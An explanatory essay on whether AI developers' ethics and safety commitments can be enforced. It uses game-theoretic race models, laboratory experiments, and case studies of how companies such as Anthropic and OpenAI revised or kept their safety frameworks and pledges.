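# Can AI ethics commitments be enforced? Competition, disagreement about values and the means of holding developers to their word

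## What an ethics commitment is and what makes one binding

An AI ethics commitment is a public promise by a company that develops AI, or by a government, to do or refrain from something for moral reasons, including safety. For example, a developer might promise not to build AI for weapons, or to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Developers and governments have made many of these promises since about 2016, though mostly no law required them to. Critics doubt that the promises bind anyone, because a developer that breaks one may reach the market sooner than a rival that keeps it.

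### From a value to a law

Fairness is a value, something people care about that doesn't specify what to do. A principle turns it into general guidance, such as "AI systems should treat job applicants fairly". A company policy sets a specific task for staff, such as comparing a hiring tool's error rates for men and women before selling it. The company has still promised nothing to outsiders and can drop the policy by internal decision. It makes a commitment when it publicly announces the test as something applicants and customers may rely on. If a customer pays for the tool and the seller agrees to run the test in return, the two have a contract, and neither can change the terms alone. A law requires every seller to run the test, including those that would never have agreed to it.

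A commitment differs from a policy because it gives someone else a claim on whoever makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the duty to keep a promise as voluntary and owed only to those who received the promise. The entry quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the recipient gains temporary authority over what the promiser does in that matter. This account fits a promise of a lift home better than it fits ethics commitments, many of which address "society" or "humanity", so it is hard to say who in particular holds the claim.

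The most important AI commitments today are in safety frameworks, published documents in which developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) class these documents as corporate policies. But publishing a framework invites outsiders to rely on it, and some laws now refer to these frameworks, so a single document can be a policy, a commitment and part of a legal duty.

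### Four ways of being bound

Conscience can bind a company to its promises because the people who work there may take them seriously. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and that the company then announced it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Conscience works even when nobody is watching, but a company can lose it when those employees leave. Thomas Hobbes thought conscience too feeble to rely on, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition" unless people fear a power that can compel them.

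Reputation binds a developer because customers may leave, recruits may go elsewhere and legislators may lose patience when they learn of a breach. Wildeford considers this a real incentive, as long as governments and the public pay attention. Timing weakens it, though, because a company gains goodwill as soon as it announces a promise, and any loss of goodwill from a breach comes later. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethical promises to gain trust or put off regulation without changing its conduct.

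Contracts and company structure are private arrangements that a court will uphold. Common-law courts generally enforce a promise given in exchange for something but not a one-sided promise, though they make exceptions for people who reasonably relied on the promise and were worse off as a result. A pledge on a company's website is usually one-sided. A developer can also limit itself by giving a board or an officer the power to block a release, but Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks they scored mostly leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

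A law binds developers whether or not they consented to it. It also changes how parties can defend their conduct. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) observe in *The Concept of Legalization* that once a rule in an international agreement is legally binding, a party has to argue from the rule's text, purpose and admissible exceptions, and can no longer simply appeal to its own interests. A voluntary promise can gain some legal force indirectly. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent may consider what other developers normally do, so a promise that most of them keep can become part of the court's standard of reasonable care.

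### Five conditions for an enforceable commitment

A commitment is enforceable when outsiders can recognise a breach, are likely to find it, and can make it cost the breaker more than it gains. A breach is an act that breaks a commitment while the commitment is in force. A developer that rewrites its promise first and acts afterwards has not committed one, however similar the result. Enforceability in this sense comes down to five conditions:

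1. The wording settles what would count as a breach.
2. Someone outside can find out whether a breach has happened.
3. Someone has standing to act, meaning a recognised right to complain and to seek a remedy.
4. The expected penalty exceeds the gain from the breach.
5. The promiser cannot rewrite the commitment at will.

Most of these resemble the criteria of Abbott and colleagues, who grade agreements by obligation (how far the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration by states on both sides of the Cold War, is moderately precise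 and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their criteria so that researchers can then study whether legal form changes conduct.

The fourth condition can be written as an inequality. Let *G* be the developer's gain from a breach, *d* the chance that someone finds it, *a* the chance that someone with standing then acts and wins, and *L* the loss that follows, including fines, lost customers and departing staff. On average, the developer loses by the breach only if *d* × *a* × *L* is greater than *G*. Suppose an early release is worth $100 million, and *d* and *a* are each one half. The loss would then have to exceed $400 million. Poor detection and weak standing can therefore make even a large penalty too small to deter a breach.

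A commitment can be enforceable without being good. For example, a promise to publish a document every January could meet all five conditions and protect nobody. A developer may also keep an important promise that no one could have enforced.

### One pledge, changed five times

Suppose a developer promises, "We will not release a model above ability T without safeguard S." T is called a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards are supposed to apply. Real safety frameworks contain many if-then commitments like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which a developer must add stronger security, deployment controls and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

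In the strongest version of the invented pledge, T is a score of 60 on a named test of how much a model helps with making pathogens, and S is a filter that a named outside laboratory has spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat. The laboratory publishes both results, a regulator can take the developer to court, and any amendment needs the regulator's consent. Releasing a model that scores 70 with no filter would clearly breach the pledge, and the developer would face a $1 billion penalty for a $100 million gain.

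If the commitment referred to "seriously dangerous abilities" instead of a score, and "appropriate safeguards" instead of a filter, the developer could respond to the laboratory's published result of 70 by saying that 70 is not serious and that its terms of service are appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that developers do use such wording, attaching phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to actions as weighty as pausing development. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score 16 companies on them, because the original wording gave no decidable test. Vague wording can still bind when a court or agency has the authority to interpret it. American competition law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and courts have worked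 out what the phrase means case by case. Where no court or agency has that authority, as Abbott and colleagues note of most international affairs, the parties whose conduct the rule governs interpret it themselves.

If the wording is restored but the developer runs the tests itself and keeps the results private, outsiders can see that a model has been released but not that it scored 70. The breach then has no consequences unless an employee reveals it. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they scored 16 companies on the promise to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero, which meant only that their public documents did not show the promise had been kept. Some of the 11 may have kept it and had security reasons for saying little.

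If the laboratory publishes again but the regulator loses its right to sue, everyone knows about the breach but no one can demand a remedy, because the laboratory made its promise to the public at large and no customer relied on it when buying anything. The only penalty is then damage to the laboratory's reputation. International law allows only states injured by a breach to complain, so it is unclear who could complain about a broken promise made to everyone.

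Suppose the regulator has its powers back, but the penalty is cut from $1 billion to $1 million. The laboratory detects the breach and the regulator wins its case, but the developer treats the penalty as a fee for breaking the pledge. It pays and does the same with its next model.

Finally, even a pledge backed by a penalty does little to bind a developer that can amend it whenever it likes. A week before the release, the developer could raise T from 60 to 80. If the model then scores 70, no safeguard is due, and there is no breach for the laboratory or the regulator to catch. When developers revise their commitments, they seem mostly to weaken them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.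 Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact share is uncertain, but other models that re-coded a sample also found mostly weakening. Some freedom to amend is surely reasonable when the technology changes this fast. Even arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw, but the standard clause requires the state to decide that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy.

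### From principles to statutes

From about 2016, companies, research bodies and governments published lists of principles for AI. In 2019, an expert group of the European Commission named seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI and a Chinese research academy issued the Beijing AI Principles. Neither document set a penalty for violations. More specific promises came in July 2023, when seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies joined within about a year. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The same year, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Other developers followed after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and by late 2025 Stelling and colleagues counted twelve developers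 with such frameworks.

Legislators then built on documents that the companies had written themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a safety framework, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to publish one. New York passed a similar law in late 2025 and Illinois in mid-2026. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could together amount to a national standard in the absence of a federal one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management but empowers government bodies to verify what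 they claim. Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* on 17 November that the state still sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The next day, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Voluntary commitments have also continued, with a White House accord in September 2026.

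### The case against enforceability

The sceptical argument has four premises.

1. Competition rewards breach. A developer that skips a promised precaution moves faster and spends less, so those that keep their promises lose ground to those that do not.
2. People disagree about the values. Governments, companies and publics differ over what fairness or safety requires, and will not submit to common rules about it.
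3. The rules cannot be stated precisely. Nobody can write down in advance what will count as "dangerous" or "adequate" for systems that do not yet exist.
4. Breaches go unfound or unpunished.

Therefore the commitments will not hold.

Different writers make different parts of this argument. Wildeford describes the pressure in the first premise as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting corners even though all would be better off if none did. Abbott and colleagues lend some support to the second premise, noting that states often settle for weakly binding agreements where norms are contested. Stelling and colleagues stress that frameworks must prepare for abilities and risks that have not yet emerged. Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often lack a means of monitoring.

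Refuting the first premise would require showing that developers lose little by keeping a promise compared with what they gain. For example, the precautions might take days rather than months, or large customers might refuse to buy from developers that skip them. It would also help to show that each developer would keep its promise if it were sure the others would keep theirs, because the temptation to break it would then come from mistrust, which assurances might remove. The argument must also cover rewriting promises, because a developer gains an advantage over its rivals by weakening a promise in much the same way as by breaking it.

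The second premise would be false if people who still disagreed about values accepted the same rule for different reasons, or accepted a procedure for settling their disputes and stuck to it when they lost. A rule about an important danger would be evidence against the third premise if independent judges, given the same facts, mostly reached the same verdict under it. A body with authority to decide doubtful cases could settle some of what the rule's text leaves open.

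The fourth premise concerns how often breaches are found and how the penalties compare with the gains, so one famous punishment would not refute it. Opponents would have to show that outsiders find a good share of breaches and that the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) is larger than the gain. Showing this would also answer most of the first premise, since a reward for breach tempts a developer only while it exceeds the expected penalty.

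## Why competition rewards breaking a promise

The argument that AI ethics commitments can't be enforced starts from the premise that competition rewards companies for breaking their promises. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. The two-company games below show which conditions lead companies to keep a promise, but the payoffs are invented, so they don't show how much a real developer would gain by breaking one.

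### Two companies and one promise

Suppose two AI developers have each promised to test a new model for three months before releasing it. Each must decide whether to keep its word without knowing what the other will do. If both run the tests, they share the market and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and gets 5, while the other gets 1. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both sell a riskier product, so each gets 2.

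| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A breaks its promise | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. If B keeps its promise, A gets 5 by breaking and 3 by keeping. If B breaks, A gets 2 by breaking and 1 by keeping. The same holds for B, so both break their promises and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each by keeping them. Wildeford sees this prisoner's dilemma in AI development.

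This can happen even if both companies are honest and sincerely prefer the outcome in which everyone tests. Trust doesn't prevent it, because A would gain 2 by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own. The companies will act differently only if the payoffs change.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a regulator has probability *q* of catching a company that breaks its promise, and the fine is *F*. A breach then costs *qF* on average. If B keeps its promise, A gets 5 − *qF* by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it, so keeping is better when *qF* is greater than 2. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 − *qF* by breaking and 1 by keeping, so keeping is better when *qF* is greater than 1. A therefore does better by keeping its promise, whatever B does, once *qF* exceeds 2. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed 8, which is more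 than the payoff of 5 from a successful breach.

A medium-sized fine makes each company want to be the only one that breaks its promise. If *qF* is 1.5, breaking alone brings 3.5, which is more than the 3 from both keeping the promise. But if the rival also breaks its promise, breaking brings only 0.5, which is less than the 1 from keeping it. One company may end up taking most of the market and paying an occasional fine, while the other keeps its promise and does worse. This assumes that the fine applies to both companies. If it applied only to those that had made the promise, a company could avoid it by promising nothing.

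### Companies that meet again

Developers release one model after another, so a company can respond to a rival's breach in the next round. Suppose the two companies play the same game repeatedly, and each keeps its promise until the other breaks it, after which neither keeps it again. Let *δ* be the value a company places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it now brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when *δ* is 2/3 or more. When *δ* is 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it 23, but when *δ* is 0.5, keeping it is worth 6 and breaking it 7.

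The promise holds without a court or regulator because a company that breaks it loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately. A weight of 2/3 makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both companies breaking their promises in every round is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If A thinks B is as likely to break its promise from the start as to keep it until A breaks its own, A needs a weight of at least 3/4 for keeping its promise to be worthwhile.

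Experiments confirm that people often fail to cooperate even when they could sustain cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people who had played games like this one for money. The paper estimates how many players would cooperate in the first round of a game with a fairly mild temptation to defect. Among people playing their first repeated game, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth repeated game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. People evidently learn from experience that cooperation benefits them when the game is likely to continue, but AI developers won't be able to learn this by repeating their race fifteen times.

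If a company can win a race for good, the next round carries less weight, because it may never happen. Suppose a company values next round's income at 95% of this round's, but there is a 40% chance that someone wins permanently before then. The weight falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, below the 2/3 needed. A breach may also make the company that commits it more likely to win, and a permanent winner has little to fear from rivals who would have punished it later. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that very rapid AI progress could make development resemble a game played only once. They also point out that the race may have no finish line. If companies just keep competing to stay ahead, there is always another round in which to respond to a breach.

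### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the case in which the finishing line is real. Much later work on AI races builds on their model, which has five steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
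3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

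Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain exceeds the loss as long as *s* is above *µ*/(*en*). Teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to that level, unless *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, in which case they take every precaution. With two fully hostile teams and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

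The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for all three states of information give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

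Adding teams makes disaster more likely in each of these cases, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking a risk. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

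Less hostility between teams makes disaster less likely, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities. When every team knows everything about them, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none if a rival is close behind.

These results depend on four assumptions. There is one race with one winner. Every precaution slows a team down, and no customer or court rewards it for being careful. Losing to a rival is bad in itself. Finally, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. The model doesn't include promises, but if a team promised to choose *s* = 1 and nothing else changed, it would gain by breaking the promise whenever the equilibrium level was lower.

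More recent models still reward the winner but change the assumptions about the market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

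*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In it, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the same progress takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. In the model, labs race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the prize, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

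These percentages depend on Gan's starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for labs to race that fast, but not that they are racing for the prize.

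### When keeping a promise pays

In the first game, a company did better by breaking its promise even if its rival kept it. Suppose instead that customers can tell which products are safe, and that they leave a company that skipped its tests if they can buy from one that didn't. The payoff for breaking the promise alone then falls from 5 to 2. If both companies skip the tests, customers have nowhere safer to go, and each company still gets 2.

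| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A breaks its promise | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A now does better by keeping its own, which gives it 3 rather than 2. If B breaks its promise, A does better by breaking its own, which gives it 2 rather than 1. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, since either both companies keep their promises or both break them. In this game, a company breaks its promise only because it fears that the other will.

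Trust therefore matters in an assurance game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that B will keep its promise, as A sees it. Keeping its own promise is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average, and breaking it is worth 2, so A keeps its promise if *p* is more than one half. Askell and colleagues used this kind of calculation to identify five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The last column of the table below applies them to this game.

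| Factor | Meaning | Effect in this game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* itself rises |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | If both keeping pays 4 instead of 3, a *p* above 1/3 is enough |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | If keeping alone pays 1.5 instead of 1, a *p* above 1/3 is enough |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival brings less | If breaking alone pays 1 instead of 2, a *p* above 1/3 is enough |
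| Shared downside | Failing to cooperate together is worse | If both breaking pays 1.5 instead of 2, a *p* above 1/3 is enough |

Askell and colleagues point out that trust can build on itself. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has more reason to trust it in return. Distrust spreads the same way. In this game, a single ambiguous incident that lowered *p* from 0.55 to 0.45 would make A break its promise, and B might then do the same.

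Companies in other industries also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies, for example, avoid this because regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive. When customers pay more for safe products, companies gain more if they all keep their safety promises, and a careful company loses less if its competitors break theirs. Liability and fines reduce what a company gains by breaking a promise.

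All of these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not be able to either. Many of the people a model could harm are not customers. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more.

### Which game AI developers are playing

What it takes for two AI companies to keep their promises depends on whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need an outside penalty or the expectation of dealing with each other for a long time, whereas in an assurance game, good evidence about each other's conduct may be enough.

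The case for an assurance game rests mostly on the risk of a disaster that would harm every side. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous to all of them that each would prefer to hold back if the others did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that speeds up for safety's sake may bring about the race it feared. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is more cautious. In its model of two countries, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks of hurrying exceed the advantage of being first, but the countries may still choose to hurry.

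Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that the same contest can be either game, depending on its details. They consider two states that can race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and don't regard a catastrophe as much worse than losing, both race. If they regard it as bad enough, they are in an assurance game, and if they regard it as worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. These results are about states and may be too optimistic for companies, whose losses in a catastrophe are limited to what they own.

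Some heads of AI companies describe themselves as players in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Amodei's preference would fit a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since players in that game also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of an assurance game because he was saying what he would do if the others held back, though he risked nothing by saying it.

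Fudenberg and Koh then ask what could go wrong even if companies have these preferences. In their model, two firms keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know their rival is rational, development stops at or before a definite point. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm considers it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, learning of a stop faster can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

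In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then resume. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their most capable models, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to what they learn. Where companies can react, openness about capabilities allows them to promise restraint on condition that others show it too.

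### People in a laboratory race

Few experiments have tested these ideas on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and included 338 people in the final analysis. The design resembles the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers that ignore safety save its cost and move faster. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A safe player earned 1 point if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

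The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. Depending on the group, the risk for someone who was unsafe in every round was 10%, 60% or 90%.

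Over an average race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. At the two higher levels of risk, both players would have been much better off if both had been safe. But the temptation to be unsafe was still strong, because a player who was unsafe in one round out of nine against a rival who was always safe would win the whole prize instead of half, with a risk of setback of only 10% even where the maximum was 90%.

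Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. For a player who had been safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after the rival did so. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

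How players responded to a rival's last move fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by being unsafe whatever the rival does. But players may have been retaliating, as people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Nobody in the experiment made a promise, and every pair faced the same competitive pressure, so the results can't show whether more competition makes people less careful or whether a promise would have restrained them.

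*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also had seven language models play the same game, in races with two to five players. The models followed very different strategies, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and changing the labels of the two options sometimes changed what they chose. For now, simulated races like these are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

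### A race to the top

Some people hope that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In a race to the top, one developer adopts a stricter safety practice and shows that it can still succeed. Customers and recruits then expect the same of its rivals, which have to adopt the practice too. If this works, a company gains by keeping its promise, and the first premise is false.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. In this market, competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But the supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position whenever other firms build on their models, so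 the pressure to improve safety may be weakest where the most serious dangers arise.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off, according to the University of Chicago article. Gan found a smaller effect. When one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if the same rule bound every lab. Gan also applied the model to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab in the model still gains as much as before by going faster.

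Rivals will slow down only if they believe the leader will keep its promise. They have little reason to match a promise that the leader can drop as soon as a competitor catches up. Zhu finds that developers mostly weaken their safety frameworks when they revise them, which gives rivals some reason for doubt. A race to the top therefore can't replace enforcement, because it needs at least one promise that others already have good reason to believe.

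## What AI companies did with their promises

What the leading AI developers have done since 2023 tests the first premise better than games with invented payoffs do. They have mostly avoided openly breaking their promises. When a promise threatened to hurt their business, they usually rewrote it first, but in a few cases they kept it and accepted the loss.

It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise, even when it looks very much as if it did. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 people familiar with the matter told reporters that the research team had never received anything close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. But three of the four years remained,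 and the company had never announced how much the team would get each year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy rested on if-then commitments, which tied a model's abilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) (Anthropic, 2026). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it did not yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

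Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. The blogger thezvi quotes this sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, taking it from an online argument in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

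Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which the company later widened. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore already depended on what rivals did.

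Anthropic never expected to manage the highest levels alone. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, that crossing a threshold would alert everyone to the danger, and that governments would be helping to put the hardest safeguards in place by the time they were due. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and legislators later required developers to publish such frameworks, but governments did not provide the help Anthropic had hoped for.

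On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The table draws on Williams and Freund and on the new text.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it can't apply the required safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
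| Security against theft of a model by a state | A requirement at higher levels of ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | At the level of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic makes a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | A single, higher threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. The written case becomes a recommendation to the industry |
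| How far ahead Anthropic specifies safeguards | Two levels beyond current models | One level |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without giving a reason. It gave up promises about later, more dangerous models but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Most of the abandoned promises had not yet required it to sacrifice anything.

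### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models came close to a threshold without clearly passing it, and the available tests, especially of biological knowledge, were inconclusive. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The second was an anti-regulatory political climate, in which governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and there had been little progress on safety in Washington. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

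The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive was blunter, telling TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

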